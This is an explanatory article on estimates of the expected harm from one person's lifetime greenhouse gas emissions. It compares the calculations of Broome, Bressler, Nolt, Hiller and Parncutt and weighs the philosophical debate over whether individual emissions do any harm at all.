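# Estimates of the expected harm from one person's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions

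## What a lifetime of emissions is and how its harm can be counted

A person's lifetime emissions are all the greenhouse gases that researchers attribute to that person from birth to death. They are usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. One tonne is the amount of a greenhouse gas that warms the planet about as much as one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) does over a stated period, commonly a hundred years. For more than a decade, philosophers and economists have tried to estimate how much harm one person's lifetime emissions do to other people.

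Any one person's share of the world's emissions is minute, but published estimates of the harm it does are large. Schulz and Bozesan (2026), in *The 2025 emissions data*, reproduce figures from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, which put world emissions in 2025 at 54.1 billion tonnes and the average American's at 17.5 tonnes, about one part in three billion. The philosopher John Broome, in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* (2023), calculates that a typical European's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by three months in total. R. Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimates that an average American's lifetime emissions cause 0.29 deaths, and another philosopher, John Nolt, estimated that they kill or gravely harm one or two people. Broome's explanation is that the total harm of climate change is so great that a tiny fraction of it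 is still a lot.

Most of the estimates rest on one multiplication:

harm = lifetime tonnes × expected harm per tonne

The expected harm of an act is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Broome multiplies 560 tonnes by 4 hours of lost life per tonne, which comes to 2,240 hours, or 93 days. Bressler multiplies 1,276 tonnes by 0.000226 deaths per tonne. Both the number of tonnes and the harm per tonne are open to dispute, and the harm per tonne is much harder to estimate.

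### What one tonne of carbon dioxide does

Carbon dioxide (CO2) absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface radiates and sends part of it back down, so the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives. Over the past decade, plants, soils and seawater absorbed 49% of the CO2 people emitted, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Uptake continues slowly after that, but as Broome notes, about a fifth of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, millennia or longer, and its natural return to rock takes millions of years.

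The warming also persists for about a thousand years after emissions stop, then declines very gradually. It is nearly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, almost regardless of when they emitted it, so it is reasonable to add a tonne emitted at age 20 to a tonne emitted at age 70. The date still matters somewhat, because an earlier tonne causes warming sooner, which gives people less time to adapt. Methane traps far more heat than CO2 while it lasts but breaks down much sooner, so any conversion into CO2 equivalent is approximate.

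### Expected, average and marginal harm

Nobody can trace a particular tonne to a particular victim. In Broome's example, a person cancels a trip and so emits one tonne less. This might prevent a hurricane that would have struck a city a hundred years later, or it might divert one onto a worse track, and no one will ever know which. Climate, the average of weather over long periods, is much more predictable. Repeated simulations show that higher emissions raise average temperatures, and researchers can use this to estimate how much harm an extra tonne does on average across all the ways the weather might turn out. This average is the expected harm, and Broome starts from it in replying to philosophers who hold that one person's emissions do no harm at all, a view he calls individual denialism.

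"Harm per tonne" can mean the average harm, which is total harm divided by total emissions, or the marginal harm, which is the extra expected harm from one more tonne, given what everyone else emits. Suppose a world emits 100 tonnes and 10 people die as a result. The average harm is 0.1 deaths per tonne. Suppose also that a 101st tonne would have a 75% chance of causing no more deaths, a 20% chance of causing one and a 5% chance of causing two. The marginal harm is then (0.75 × 0) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3 deaths. Using the average to estimate the effect of the extra tonne would understate it by a factor of three.

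How far average and marginal harm differ depends on how harm grows with warming. Warming is nearly proportional to tonnes emitted, so if harm were proportional to warming, average and marginal harm would be the same. In a 2016 reply to critics, summarised in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome 2024), Broome argues that the harm of cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity. Bressler disagrees, at least about deaths from heat and cold. In Bressler's projections, these deaths stay fairly level up to 2°C of warming and then rise faster and faster, so an extra tonne does more harm than the average tonne.

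Bressler also argues that marginal harm is the right quantity for an individual's decisions, because one household's or company's emissions are a small addition to the world's. That seems correct for someone deciding whether to emit, while average harm is relevant to dividing responsibility for the total. A drawback of marginal harm is that calculating it requires an emissions scenario, which is an assumed path of world emissions. Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne falls by about half if the world cuts its emissions steeply instead of continuing on a high path.

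### Counting the tonnes

Lifetime figures come from national averages, because no one measures a person's emissions over a whole life. Bressler multiplied a country's CO2 emissions per head in 2017 by its life expectancy at birth that year. For the United States the result is 1,276 tonnes, or about 16 tonnes a year for 79 years. The same method gives 347 tonnes for the average person in the world and 127 for the average Indian. The figure of 1,200 tonnes sometimes given for an American equals 15 tonnes a year for 80 years.

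Broome's 560 tonnes for a European equals 7 tonnes a year for 80 years. That annual rate fits either the European Union's emissions of CO2 alone in 2015 or its emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2025, which were 7 tonnes per person. For 2015, EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) lists 3,082 million tonnes of CO2 for the present 27 member countries, which is close to 7 tonnes for each of today's inhabitants.

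Counting all greenhouse gases instead of CO2 alone raises the world total by about a third. In 2024, CO2 made up 74.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and methane 17.9%, according to EDGAR, and nitrous oxide and industrial fluorinated gases made up the rest. Bressler defines the harm per tonne in CO2 equivalent but counts only CO2 in the lifetime total, so the estimate of 0.29 deaths excludes an American's share of methane from cattle, landfills and gas wells.

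A person's total also depends on which emissions are assigned to them. National figures are usually territorial, meaning that they cover what people emit inside a country's borders. Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions per capita* (2026) explains that territorial accounting assigns the CO2 from making imported steel to the country that made it. Consumption-based accounting assigns it to the buyer instead, which raises the total for countries whose imports embody more carbon than their exports. The territorial CO2 series also omits deforestation and other land-use changes, and it assigns international flights and shipping to no country. Those flights and ships produced 3.3% of the world's fossil CO2 in 2024. For someone who often flies abroad, the national average could miss one of their largest sources of emissions.

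On either basis, the average includes a great deal that no individual chose, because it divides the emissions of hospitals, armies, roads and power stations equally among the population. In 2025 Germans emitted 8.0 tonnes of greenhouse gas per head and the French 5.65. Schulz and Bozesan attribute the gap mainly to electricity, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors. For CO2 alone, the gap was wider in 2024, at 7.03 tonnes per head against 4.12, according to Destatis, Germany's statistical office. A French person can therefore have a smaller lifetime total than a German without living more frugally. In the Columbia Climate School's *More Carbon Emissions Will Kill More People. Here's How Many*, Bressler advises people not to take the per-person death figures too personally, because emissions depend so heavily on the technology and culture of the place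 where someone lives.

So 1,276 tonnes is a fair estimate of what American society emits per person over a lifetime, but not of what one American could avoid by living differently. It also doesn't show how much emissions differ between a frequent flyer and a neighbour who has never owned a car.

### Someone born now

The lifetime totals repeat one year's emissions for about eight decades, so more recent data change them. Climate Change Tracker's *United States of America's Progress and Recent Impact*, from a climate data website, gives 18.1 tonnes of all greenhouse gases per American in 2025, about 80% of it CO2. This is slightly more than EDGAR's figure. For the European Union, EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* lists 2,445 million tonnes of fossil CO2 and 443 million people in 2025, or 5.5 tonnes each. If those rates never changed, emissions over 80 years would add up as follows.

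| Person and gases counted | Tonnes a year, 2025 | Tonnes over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| American, CO2 only | 14.4 | about 1,150 |
| American, all gases | 17.5 to 18.1 | about 1,400 to 1,450 |
| European Union resident, CO2 only | 5.5 | about 440 |
| European Union resident, all gases | 7.1 | about 565 |

The rates have been changing, however. American CO2 emissions fell from 5,929 million tonnes in 2000 to 4,632 million in 2024, and the European Union's fell by 35% between 1990 and 2024, according to EDGAR. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) records a 31% fall in greenhouse gas emissions over the same 34 years across the mainly developed countries listed in Annex I of the United Nations climate convention. But American greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.2% in 2025, and Schulz and Bozesan calculate that this made up about a third of the world's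 increase.

If American emissions per head start at 17.5 tonnes a year and fall by 1% a year, roughly the pace at which the country's total CO2 has fallen since 2000, someone born now who lives to 80 would emit about 970 tonnes, compared with 1,400 if emissions stayed constant. A European starting at 7.1 tonnes, with a fall of 2.5% a year (near the European Union's pace for CO2 since 2015), would emit about 245. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero over the next 25 years, the totals would be about 220 tonnes for the American and 90 for the European. Even these are far above the 43 tonnes of CO2 that an older analysis on the website Skeptical Science allowed a person born at the time, as a world average, if warming was to stop at 1.5°C, the strictest target.

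For older Americans, such as those now in their seventies, however, 1,276 tonnes is probably too low. Climate Change Tracker's *United States of America's Historic Contribution to Global Warming Since 1850* puts the country's long-run average at about 25 tonnes per person per year, well above the present rate.

The two factors in the formula, lifetime emissions and harm per tonne, are also correlated. An American born today will emit only 220 tonnes if countries act seriously on climate change, and each tonne will probably do less harm in that case as well. An estimate that combines unchanged lifetime emissions with the harm per tonne from a low-emissions scenario, or the reverse, is therefore inconsistent. Bressler partly avoids the problem by calculating the effect of adding all 1,276 tonnes in the single year 2020. The Columbia Climate School accordingly warns against reading the result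 as a forecast that each living American will kill 0.29 people.

### Deaths, life-years and money

Estimates of harm per tonne come in three units. Deaths are the easiest to grasp, and counting them doesn't require putting a price on a life. But a count of deaths gives the same weight to a child as to a frail 90-year-old who dies a few weeks early. Bressler's estimate of 0.29 deaths from an American's lifetime emissions amounts to about three years of life lost if each victim would otherwise have lived another ten years, and nearly twelve if each would have lived another forty.

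Counting life-years, each one year of one person's life, corrects for that. Broome's figure of 4 hours per tonne uses this unit. The 4 hours are a sum over everyone in the world, and Broome stresses that no particular person need lose that amount. A total in life-years therefore doesn't show how the loss is distributed, since three months could come from a small chance of one early death or from slight losses to a great many people. It also leaves out the harm climate change does to people without killing them, such as ruining a harvest or forcing a family to move.

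All of this harm can be expressed in money. The social cost of carbon is the present money value of the expected harm from one more tonne of CO2. Broome uses an estimate of $185 from the research institute Resources for the Future, which puts the harm from a European's 560 tonnes at a little over $100,000. A money figure can be compared directly with the cost of preventing the emission, but it depends on several moral judgements that it doesn't show. One is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the weight they give to future harms. At the rates they usually use, goods more than two hundred years away count for almost nothing. Another is the value of a life. About half of the $185 comes from deaths, which the economists behind the estimate valued by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. This makes a death in a poor country count for less than one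 in a rich country.

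## Nolt's estimate of one person's share of the total harm

In 2011, John Nolt of the University of Tennessee published an early and often cited estimate in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* He divided the total harm of climate change among the people whose emissions cause it, which gave one or two victims per average American. He hoped this result would make it harder for people to dismiss their own emissions as trivial.

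### The calculation

The philosopher Jason Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, restates the calculation in a commentary from the same issue of the journal. It starts with an average American born in 1960 and counts that person's emissions until 2040, at the age of 80. The musicologist Richard Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, gives Nolt's lifetime total as 1,840 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 23 tonnes a year. By Nolt's rough estimate, this is one two-billionth of all the greenhouse gas that will have contributed to climate change by 2040. Nolt then assumes that climate change will harm a certain number of people over the next thousand years, and assigns the American the same fraction of them:

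people harmed per American = people harmed by climate change ÷ 2 billion

Two billion victims therefore give one victim per American, and four billion give two. Two hundred million would give a tenth of a victim.

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson points out in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that Nolt's claim is conditional on the number of victims. Nolt wrote that if "as few as four billion people (about 4%)" suffer or die because of current and near-term emissions, the average American causes the serious suffering or death of two. But Nolt didn't explicitly defend the "if". The 4% implies that about 100 billion people will live during the next thousand years, which seems a reasonable guess, since a steady population of 8 billion with 80-year lives would produce that total. It is much harder to say whether climate change will gravely harm one in 25 of them or one in 500, and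 the estimate of harm per American is proportional to that fraction.

The share of emissions is easier to check. Multiplying 1,840 tonnes by two billion gives 3.68 trillion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Since a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of CO2, this equals about a trillion tonnes of carbon, which would warm the planet by about 2°C on the approximation Parncutt uses. At the 2025 rate of 54.1 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, the world would take 68 years to emit 3.68 trillion tonnes, so that is a plausible total for emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2040. The share would be smaller for someone born now. If American emissions fall by 1% a year, that person's lifetime emissions would come to about 970 tonnes, and four billion victims would then mean roughly one per American instead of two.

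Odenbaugh (2011), in *This American Life*, notes that Nolt uses the mean emissions of the United States and ignores the "porousness" of nations, such as their trade in imported goods. Lauren Hartzell's commentary, *Responsibility for Emissions* (2011), calls the analysis helpful, though rough, which seems fair.

Nolt also counts people who "suffer and/or die" together. Four billion victims could mean four billion early deaths, or far fewer deaths and a great deal of hunger and illness. Nolt's estimate of one or two victims is therefore not directly comparable with Bressler's 0.29 deaths.

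### A Sunday drive

In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, the philosopher Avram Hiller converts Nolt's lifetime estimate into harm per kilogram, which is more useful for individual decisions such as whether to drive. If Nolt is right, each kilogram of CO2 equivalent causes an expected 0.43 person-hours of serious harm. A 25-mile Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car emits 14.1 kg, so it would cause about six hours of expected harm, which Hiller compares to ruining a stranger's afternoon. A 2,500-mile round trip by air would cause about 20 days.

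Hiller also expresses the drive's expected harm as a risk. A life of 25,000 days contains 100,000 six-hour periods, so six hours of expected harm is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining a whole life. That is about 36 times the chance of a fatal crash on a drive of the same length in the United States, which Hiller puts at 1 in 3.6 million.

These figures are roughly consistent with Nolt's. The drive emits about one 130,000th of 1,840 tonnes, so the risk should be 1 in 130,000 if a lifetime of emissions has one victim and 1 in 65,000 if it has two. Hiller's figure lies between them. Working backwards, 0.43 hours per kilogram makes about 790,000 hours over a lifetime, or 1.3 lives of 25,000 days. (Hiller at one point defines a day of harm as 1/100,000 of a life when it should be 1/25,000, but the slip doesn't affect the results.)

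However, the conversion counts each of Nolt's victims as losing an entire life, although many might suffer and survive. Hiller's figure is 430 hours per tonne, over a hundred times Broome's 4 hours. The two figures would match if each of two billion victims lost about ten months of life rather than an entire life. The six-hour figure is therefore best understood as the result of a pessimistic reading of Nolt's assumption.

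One might also object that 100,000 ruined afternoons are not as bad as one ruined life. Hiller is willing to grant this and rely instead on the risk of ruining one life. Suppose that whenever you went for a drive, a machine drew a number between 1 and 100,000, and one particular number would ruin somebody's life. Hiller thinks this should at least make you doubt whether the drive was acceptable. The risk version is more persuasive because it doesn't require adding up small harms to different people.

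### The diluted poison

Kawall's main objection is that a small share in harming very many people may not be equivalent to harming one person. Suppose an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people. Dividing the dose would probably harm no one. Kawall argues that the two options would be equivalent under Nolt's reasoning, and that greenhouse gas is more like the diluted poison because it disperses through the atmosphere.

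The example works because nobody else is handing out poison. If two billion people each chose the second option, every victim would receive a full dose and die. That would be two billion deaths, or one per poisoner, which is Nolt's result. Kawall partly anticipates this, conceding in a footnote that the analogy is imperfect because people know or should know that billions of others are also emitting and that the joint effect could be devastating. Kawall himself holds that a person's emissions cause harm in conjunction with those of others.

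The objection still exposes a gap in Nolt's argument. Even with two billion poisoners, dividing the number of deaths by the number of poisoners doesn't show what would happen if one of them stopped. Each victim would receive very slightly less than a full dose and might die anyway.

Philosophers also disagree about whether spreading a harm thinly makes it morally less serious. Augustin Fragnière uses a distinction between "concentrated" and "spread" harm to argue for a limit on how much climate duties can demand of individuals. *The Demandingness of Individual Climate Duties* (2021), a reply to Fragnière, argues that the distinction doesn't justify such a limit.

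Kawall also raises a practical worry about what would happen if Nolt's American decided in 2010, at the age of 50, to emit almost nothing. On Nolt's figures she is already responsible for more than half a victim, and cutting the rest of her emissions might mean losing her job and decent healthcare. She could end up suffering as much as the people she spared. This is a good argument against demanding near-zero emissions from one person in an economy that runs on fossil fuels. It is a weaker argument against Nolt's number, which measures the harm done by emitting, not the hardship of stopping. Kawall also agrees that many Americans could cut their emissions significantly while improving their own lives.

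Kawall recommends political action and, among personal choices, having one fewer child, which would prevent the emissions of forty descendants, one in each of forty generations. But this assumes that people will keep emitting for about a thousand years. If the world stops emitting within a generation or two, most of those descendants would emit nothing.

### When average harm can stand in for marginal harm

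Hiller responds to the gap in Nolt's argument by treating average harm as only a proxy for marginal harm. Hiller accepts that the two can differ, but claims that the average is a reasonable estimate when nobody knows where the thresholds are.

Suppose that every millionth tonne triggers a flood that kills 200 people, and the other tonnes do nothing. The average harm is 0.0002 deaths per tonne. Someone who emits one tonne without knowing how close the next flood is has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, so the expected harm is 200 ÷ 1,000,000, which is also 0.0002 deaths. If that person knew that a flood had just occurred, they would know that their tonne would do no harm, and the average would be misleading, but no one has such knowledge about the climate.

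The proxy also fails if a catastrophe will happen whatever any individual does. Total and average harm would then be enormous, but one more tonne would add little. Hiller replies that catastrophes can be more or less severe, that delaying one is worthwhile, and that one is by no means certain to occur.

Nolt's method could also understate the harm of a tonne emitted now. If the atmosphere could absorb a small quantity of greenhouse gas without ill effect, the earliest tonnes did no harm and later ones must do more than the average. Hiller expects this to make the marginal harm only slightly larger than the average. Bressler and Broome disagree about whether harm rises much faster than emissions. If it does, Nolt's method could far understate the harm of a tonne emitted now.

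### Parncutt's 1,000-tonne rule

Parncutt divides a total in the same way but counts only deaths. Parncutt assumes that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon will warm the planet by about 2°C and that this will kill a billion people, mostly in poor countries and over one to two centuries. The result is one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or 3,700 tonnes of CO2, the unit most other estimates use.

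Parncutt calls the figure of a billion deaths an educated guess. About 10 million people a year die from causes connected with poverty, such as hunger and preventable disease. Parncutt considers it reasonable to assume that climate change will double this number for a century, adding 10 million deaths a year, or a billion in total. Increasing it by half for two centuries would add the same total. Parncutt supports the assumption by listing likely effects on food, water, migration and war, but doesn't model how many people each would kill.

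Parncutt's likely range is 300 million to 3 billion deaths. Parncutt gets the low figure by assuming that deaths from poverty are 30% higher for a century, and the high figure by assuming that several catastrophes each kill 10 million people a year for a century. The table shows what Nolt's and Parncutt's totals imply for the 1,276 tonnes of CO2 that Bressler attributes to an average American.

| Assumed harm from a trillion tonnes of carbon | Tonnes of CO2 per victim | Victims of 1,276 tonnes |
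|---|---|---|
| Nolt: 4 billion people suffer or die | 920 | 1.4 |
| Nolt: 2 billion people suffer or die | 1,840 | 0.7 |
| Parncutt, likely worst case: 3 billion deaths | 1,200 | 1.0 |
| Parncutt, central estimate: 1 billion deaths | 3,700 | 0.35 |
| Parncutt, likely best case: 300 million deaths | 12,000 | 0.1 |

Parncutt calls one billion deaths the expected value, but on the article's assumptions it is the median. The assumed distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so 3 billion deaths are about as likely as 300 million. The high outcomes raise the mean to nearly 2 billion. Expected harm would then be about one death per 2,000 tonnes of CO2, almost twice what the rule implies.

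Other projections are much lower than Parncutt's 10 million deaths a year. Parncutt cites a forecast of about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress, a fortieth as many. *Ten Million a Year* (London Review of Books, 2021) reports projections for the end of the century by the Climate Impact Lab, a group of scientists and economists. The group projects fewer than 20 deaths per 100,000 people a year in a plausible scenario and 73 in an implausibly high one. Parncutt's figure would be 100 per 100,000 in a world of 10 billion people.

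Parncutt responds to lower figures by arguing that many studies focus on extreme temperatures and may miss the main causes of death, above all hunger and disease among the poor. That criticism is fair, but it shows only that the true number is probably higher than those studies estimate, not that it is a billion. A later article, *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, also mentions 10 million extra deaths a year, but it derives that figure from the predicted total, so the figure is not separate evidence for that total. Parncutt (2024), in *Modeling climate mortality*, proposes using death-toll predictions in lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, which would then rely heavily on an order-of-magnitude guess.

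The rule is also an average, and Parncutt expects deaths to rise faster than emissions. He assumes that burning 5 trillion tonnes of carbon would kill about 10 billion people, nearly everyone, which means one death per 440 tonnes beyond the first trillion. Carbon Independent's *Mortality and other harms from climate change* lists figures from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries that rise even more steeply at first, from 80 million deaths at 1.5°C to 800 million at 2°C. The actuaries gave no rationale for these figures. If they were right, the last half degree of warming would account for nine-tenths of the deaths at 2°C, and a tonne emitted during it would do more than three times the average harm.

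Carbon Independent also compares Parncutt's 3,700 tonnes per death with Bressler's 4,434 and concludes that each 4,000 tonnes of CO2 causes about one death. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bressler counts deaths from heat and cold up to 2100, while Parncutt counts deaths from every cause over a longer period. If hunger, disease and war kill as many people as Parncutt expects, the two figures should differ widely.

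## Whether one person's emissions do any harm

Nolt, Parncutt and Bressler all assume that each person's emissions do some of the harm of climate change. People whom Broome calls individual denialists accept that humanity's emissions together do terrible harm, but hold that no single person's emissions add to it. If they were right, one American's emissions would cause zero deaths, not 0.29.

### The case for no harm

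Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) is the best-known defence of the view that one person's emissions do no harm. His example is driving a gas-guzzling SUV just for fun. Godoy (2017) explains in *What's the Harm in Climate Change?* that Sinnott-Armstrong argues the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. The planet would warm without it because so many other people are emitting, and the drive could not warm the planet by itself. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that governments ought to act and that citizens should press them to, but that citizens may keep driving for fun in the meantime.

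Some acts seem harmful even though they are neither necessary nor sufficient for the result. Suppose four people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone trapped inside, although three would be enough. A fifth person who joins in makes no difference to the outcome, but few would call that act harmless. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the fifth person intends harm and the Sunday driver doesn't. He adds that people usually reserve the word "cause" for something unusual. They say that friction lit a match, not that oxygen did, and he considers driving as normal as the presence of oxygen. But a careless driver who kills a pedestrian harms her, even though the killing is unintentional and driving is a normal activity.

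Godoy objects that the same test would excuse whole countries, since the planet would also have warmed without any one of them. He finds similar reasoning in a 2014 State Department report on the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which concluded that approving or rejecting any one such project would probably have little effect on how fast companies extracted the oil. The test is weak because it concerns global warming as a whole, and a drive could be neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming but still add to the number of people that warming kills.

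A stronger version of denialism holds that the drive adds nothing. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, compares the drive to adding one drop of water to a flood a metre deep and 18 square kilometres in area. Burning a gallon of fuel adds to the CO2 in the atmosphere in roughly the same proportion. But the comparison understates the total harm. A flood of that size might kill thousands of people, whereas Parncutt expects climate change to kill a billion.

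In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong defend the stronger version by arguing that climate harm is emergent. In their view, dangerous climate impacts come only from large groups of molecules. They compare this to oil, which is slimy in a puddle although a single molecule isn't, and to baldness, which plucking one hair never causes. Vance illustrates the idea with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch, increasing the current through a victim too slightly for the victim to feel the change. Together they cause severe pain, but no particular turn seems to start it or make it worse.

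### Why some emissions must make a difference

Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, points out that deaths are discrete, so they can't increase smoothly with emissions. Death has no vague boundary, unlike baldness and perhaps pain. If a large quantity of greenhouse gas causes deaths that a smaller quantity wouldn't, the number of deaths must change somewhere between the two. Broome says that "only zeros add up to zero", meaning that most small additions may do nothing, but they can't all do nothing.

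The blog post *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) applies the same reasoning to one of Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's examples. They find it implausible that one more molecule of oil makes an engine any less likely to fail. Suppose someone runs the engine repeatedly, each time with one more molecule of oil. It fails with very little oil and survives with plenty, so there must be a first run in which it survives. If failure is a matter of chance, the chance must change somewhere along the series. A single molecule can also determine whether an emergent property appears, since the crystal structure of ice requires at least 275 water molecules.

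This reasoning also works for gradual suffering. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman (2014), in *Consequentialism, Climate Harm and Individual Obligations*, imagine a Bangladeshi woman who lives under many concentrations of greenhouse gas, many times each and in random order, and rates her suffering from 0 to 10 each time. Her ratings will be inconsistent, but if they average near 0 at the lowest concentration and near 10 at the highest, the average must rise between some neighbouring concentrations. So at least some drives make her life worse in expectation, even if she can't reliably feel the difference. The same experiment would undermine the claim that none of the thousand torturers adds to the victim's pain.

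The philosopher Mark Budolfson offers another argument, which grants that one person's emissions could trigger a catastrophe. In a passage that Vance quotes, he says that if your emissions pushed the climate past a tipping point this week, someone else's would have done so at essentially the same time without yours. His *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility* defends the underlying principle that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile.

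The world emits about 1,700 tonnes of CO2 equivalent every second, so avoiding even an average American's lifetime emissions would delay a tipping point by less than a second. But a one-second delay to all the harm of climate change is not trivial. If the death toll rose to a million people a year, and the whole rise came one second later, total deaths by then would be lower by about 0.03, the number that occur in one second at that rate. The delay would prevent deaths rather than just postpone them by a second. Someone who barely survives a heatwave because it was very slightly cooler doesn't die when warming catches up, because the heatwave has passed. And once the world stops emitting, its total emissions would stay lower by the amount avoided. Budolfson's argument is more persuasive for a single irreversible event, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

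### Broome's argument from chaos

Broome (2019) argues in *Against Denialism* that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. In *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, Bakshi (2023) quotes its main passages and reconstructs the argument. A slightly simplified version follows.

1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change in it eventually leads to completely different weather.
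2. A Sunday drive makes a small change in the atmosphere.
3. Different weather endangers different people. Typhoons form at other times and places, cholera breaks out elsewhere, and some people die who would have lived, while others live who would have died.
4. Nobody can know whether the drive will do more harm than good. The chances are about equal.
5. When people can't know the results of an act, they should judge it by its expected harm or benefit.
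6. Emitting does expected harm, which the social cost of carbon measures.

Individual denialists claim that the drive does no harm at all, so on this argument they are mistaken.

The first step rests on well-established science. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman report that in modern weather models, the difference between two almost identical starting states doubles every few days. If it doubled every four days, a difference of one part in a million billion would grow as large as the weather itself in about 200 days. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, explains that on Broome's view, a tornado can occur that wouldn't have occurred without one person's emissions, although that person is only one of its causes. Many other people could also have prevented it by emitting less, or even by emitting more.

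Broome goes further and says the drive is certain to do some good or some harm. This seems too strong. Cullity cites research suggesting that very small disturbances usually don't grow into changes in large storms, though they sometimes can. If so, some drives have no effect on who lives or dies. Cullity argues that this doesn't matter morally, because the expected harm is what counts in either case. Dumping toxic waste near a town can be reckless even if the waste probably won't reach the water supply, and even if it never does.

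The chaotic nature of weather also creates a problem for denialists, who claim that individuals cause no climate harm. In *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, Mintz-Woo (2019) asks what grounds they have for this claim. The fact that nobody can trace a storm to a particular car trip isn't enough to support it, since nobody could trace the storm even if the trip had caused it.

### How nearly equal odds can leave a net harm

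Steps 4 and 6 are consistent because the drive's chances of doing good and harm are only about equal, so the two don't fully cancel out. Suppose an act has a 51% chance of causing 100 deaths and a 49% chance of preventing 100. The expected result is (0.51 × 100) − (0.49 × 100) = 2 extra deaths.

The imbalance is far smaller for a single drive. Hiller's 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kg. At Bressler's rate of 0.000226 deaths per tonne, that is about 0.0000032 expected deaths, or one death per 314,000 drives. If the drive will either cause or prevent a storm that kills 1,000 people, a 50.00000016% chance of causing it and a 49.99999984% chance of preventing it would produce that expected harm. No experiment on a single drive could detect such an imbalance.

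The reason to expect harm from one person's emissions is that CO2 traps heat. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman compare a single drive with a choice between walking in a park and walking by a lake. Either walk might set off a hurricane, but there is no reason to think one is more likely to, so the possible harms and benefits cancel out. Similarly, a butterfly's wings change when storms occur but not how much energy the atmosphere receives. A car's exhaust also changes when storms occur, but its CO2 warms the climate too. Since a hotter climate has more harmful weather on balance, the drive makes harm slightly more likely.

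Morgan-Knapp and Goodman estimate the size of the shift as Hiller does. They reason that since the driver can't know which emissions will trigger an extra flood or drought, the drive's expected harm is its proportional share of the total harm. Like Nolt's estimate, this could be too low if harm accelerates with warming, but that is no reason to think the expected harm is zero.

*Collective Action and Climate Change* (Chellappah, 2025) defends the same argument with invented figures, in which a drive might raise the chance of five droughts in a year from 0.01% to 0.010001%. Chellappah also claims that a drive's possible effects follow a normal distribution centred on a harmful average, but the argument works with any distribution whose average is harmful.

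Bakshi objects that Broome begs the question by using the social cost of carbon. In one leading model, economists calculate it by comparing two futures that are identical except for an extra billion tonnes of carbon, then dividing the difference in harm by a billion to get the harm per tonne. Someone who denies that one person's emissions do harm can accept that a billion tonnes do harm and still deny that the result applies to the few kilograms from a single drive.

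This is Bakshi's most interesting objection, because no model can pick out the effect of one tonne. However, if people emitted the billion tonnes one at a time, the expected harms of the individual tonnes would add up to the expected harm of the whole, and their average would be the figure that economists calculate. To escape this conclusion, a denialist would need a reason to think that today's tonne is one of the harmless ones, and such a reason is very hard to find because the weather is unpredictable. Bakshi also accuses Broome of treating responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among emitters. That might be a fair criticism of Nolt, but the social cost of carbon is a difference between two possible futures, so calculating it doesn't require dividing up responsibility.

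### Breathing and staying at home

Bakshi argues that Broome's reasoning would also forbid harmless activities. A person breathes out about a kilogram of CO2 a day. If you could skip one breath every two days without any effect on yourself, taking that breath would still change the atmosphere slightly, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, nobody can know what storms would follow. Bakshi concludes that Broome's reasoning requires you to skip the breath, and that any theory with this result is unacceptable. The same reasoning would apply to exercise, which can raise a person's CO2 output eightfold, and to playing the clarinet.

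Breathing doesn't warm the planet, on the usual explanation, because the carbon in it comes from food, and so from plants that recently took it out of the air. Bakshi says Broome can't use this explanation, because only expected harm matters in his argument. But the explanation is a reason to think that the expected harm of breathing is close to zero. A breath may change which storms occur, as a walk by the lake may, but it adds almost nothing to the long-term stock of CO2 and so hardly changes the odds of harm. Holding your breath wouldn't help much anyway, since your body would release most of the same CO2 in your next breath.

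The clarinet is a better example if the player practises in a room with gas heating, because burning gas does add carbon to the air. Exercise also makes people eat more, and farming uses fossil fuels. These activities therefore do some expected harm, though very little. Even if the whole kilogram of carbon dioxide a person breathes out each day came from fossil fuel, the harm at Broome's rate of 4 hours of life per tonne would be 14 seconds, or less than a thousandth of a second per breath. Bakshi is right that too many innocent acts would be wrong if any expected harm, however small, made an act wrong, but it doesn't follow that those acts do no expected harm.

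Bakshi's other main objection is that Broome's argument implies that not driving is wrong too. Anything you do instead, even sitting in your room, disturbs the atmosphere and changes which storms occur. Bakshi infers that not driving also does expected harm, and that you therefore act wrongly whatever you do.

This objection fails because expected harm is a comparison between alternatives. If driving leads to 0.0000032 more expected deaths than staying at home, then staying at home leads to 0.0000032 fewer than driving, so they can't each be worse than the other. Bakshi is right that staying at home might cause a typhoon, but a typhoon is no more likely if you stay at home than if you drive.

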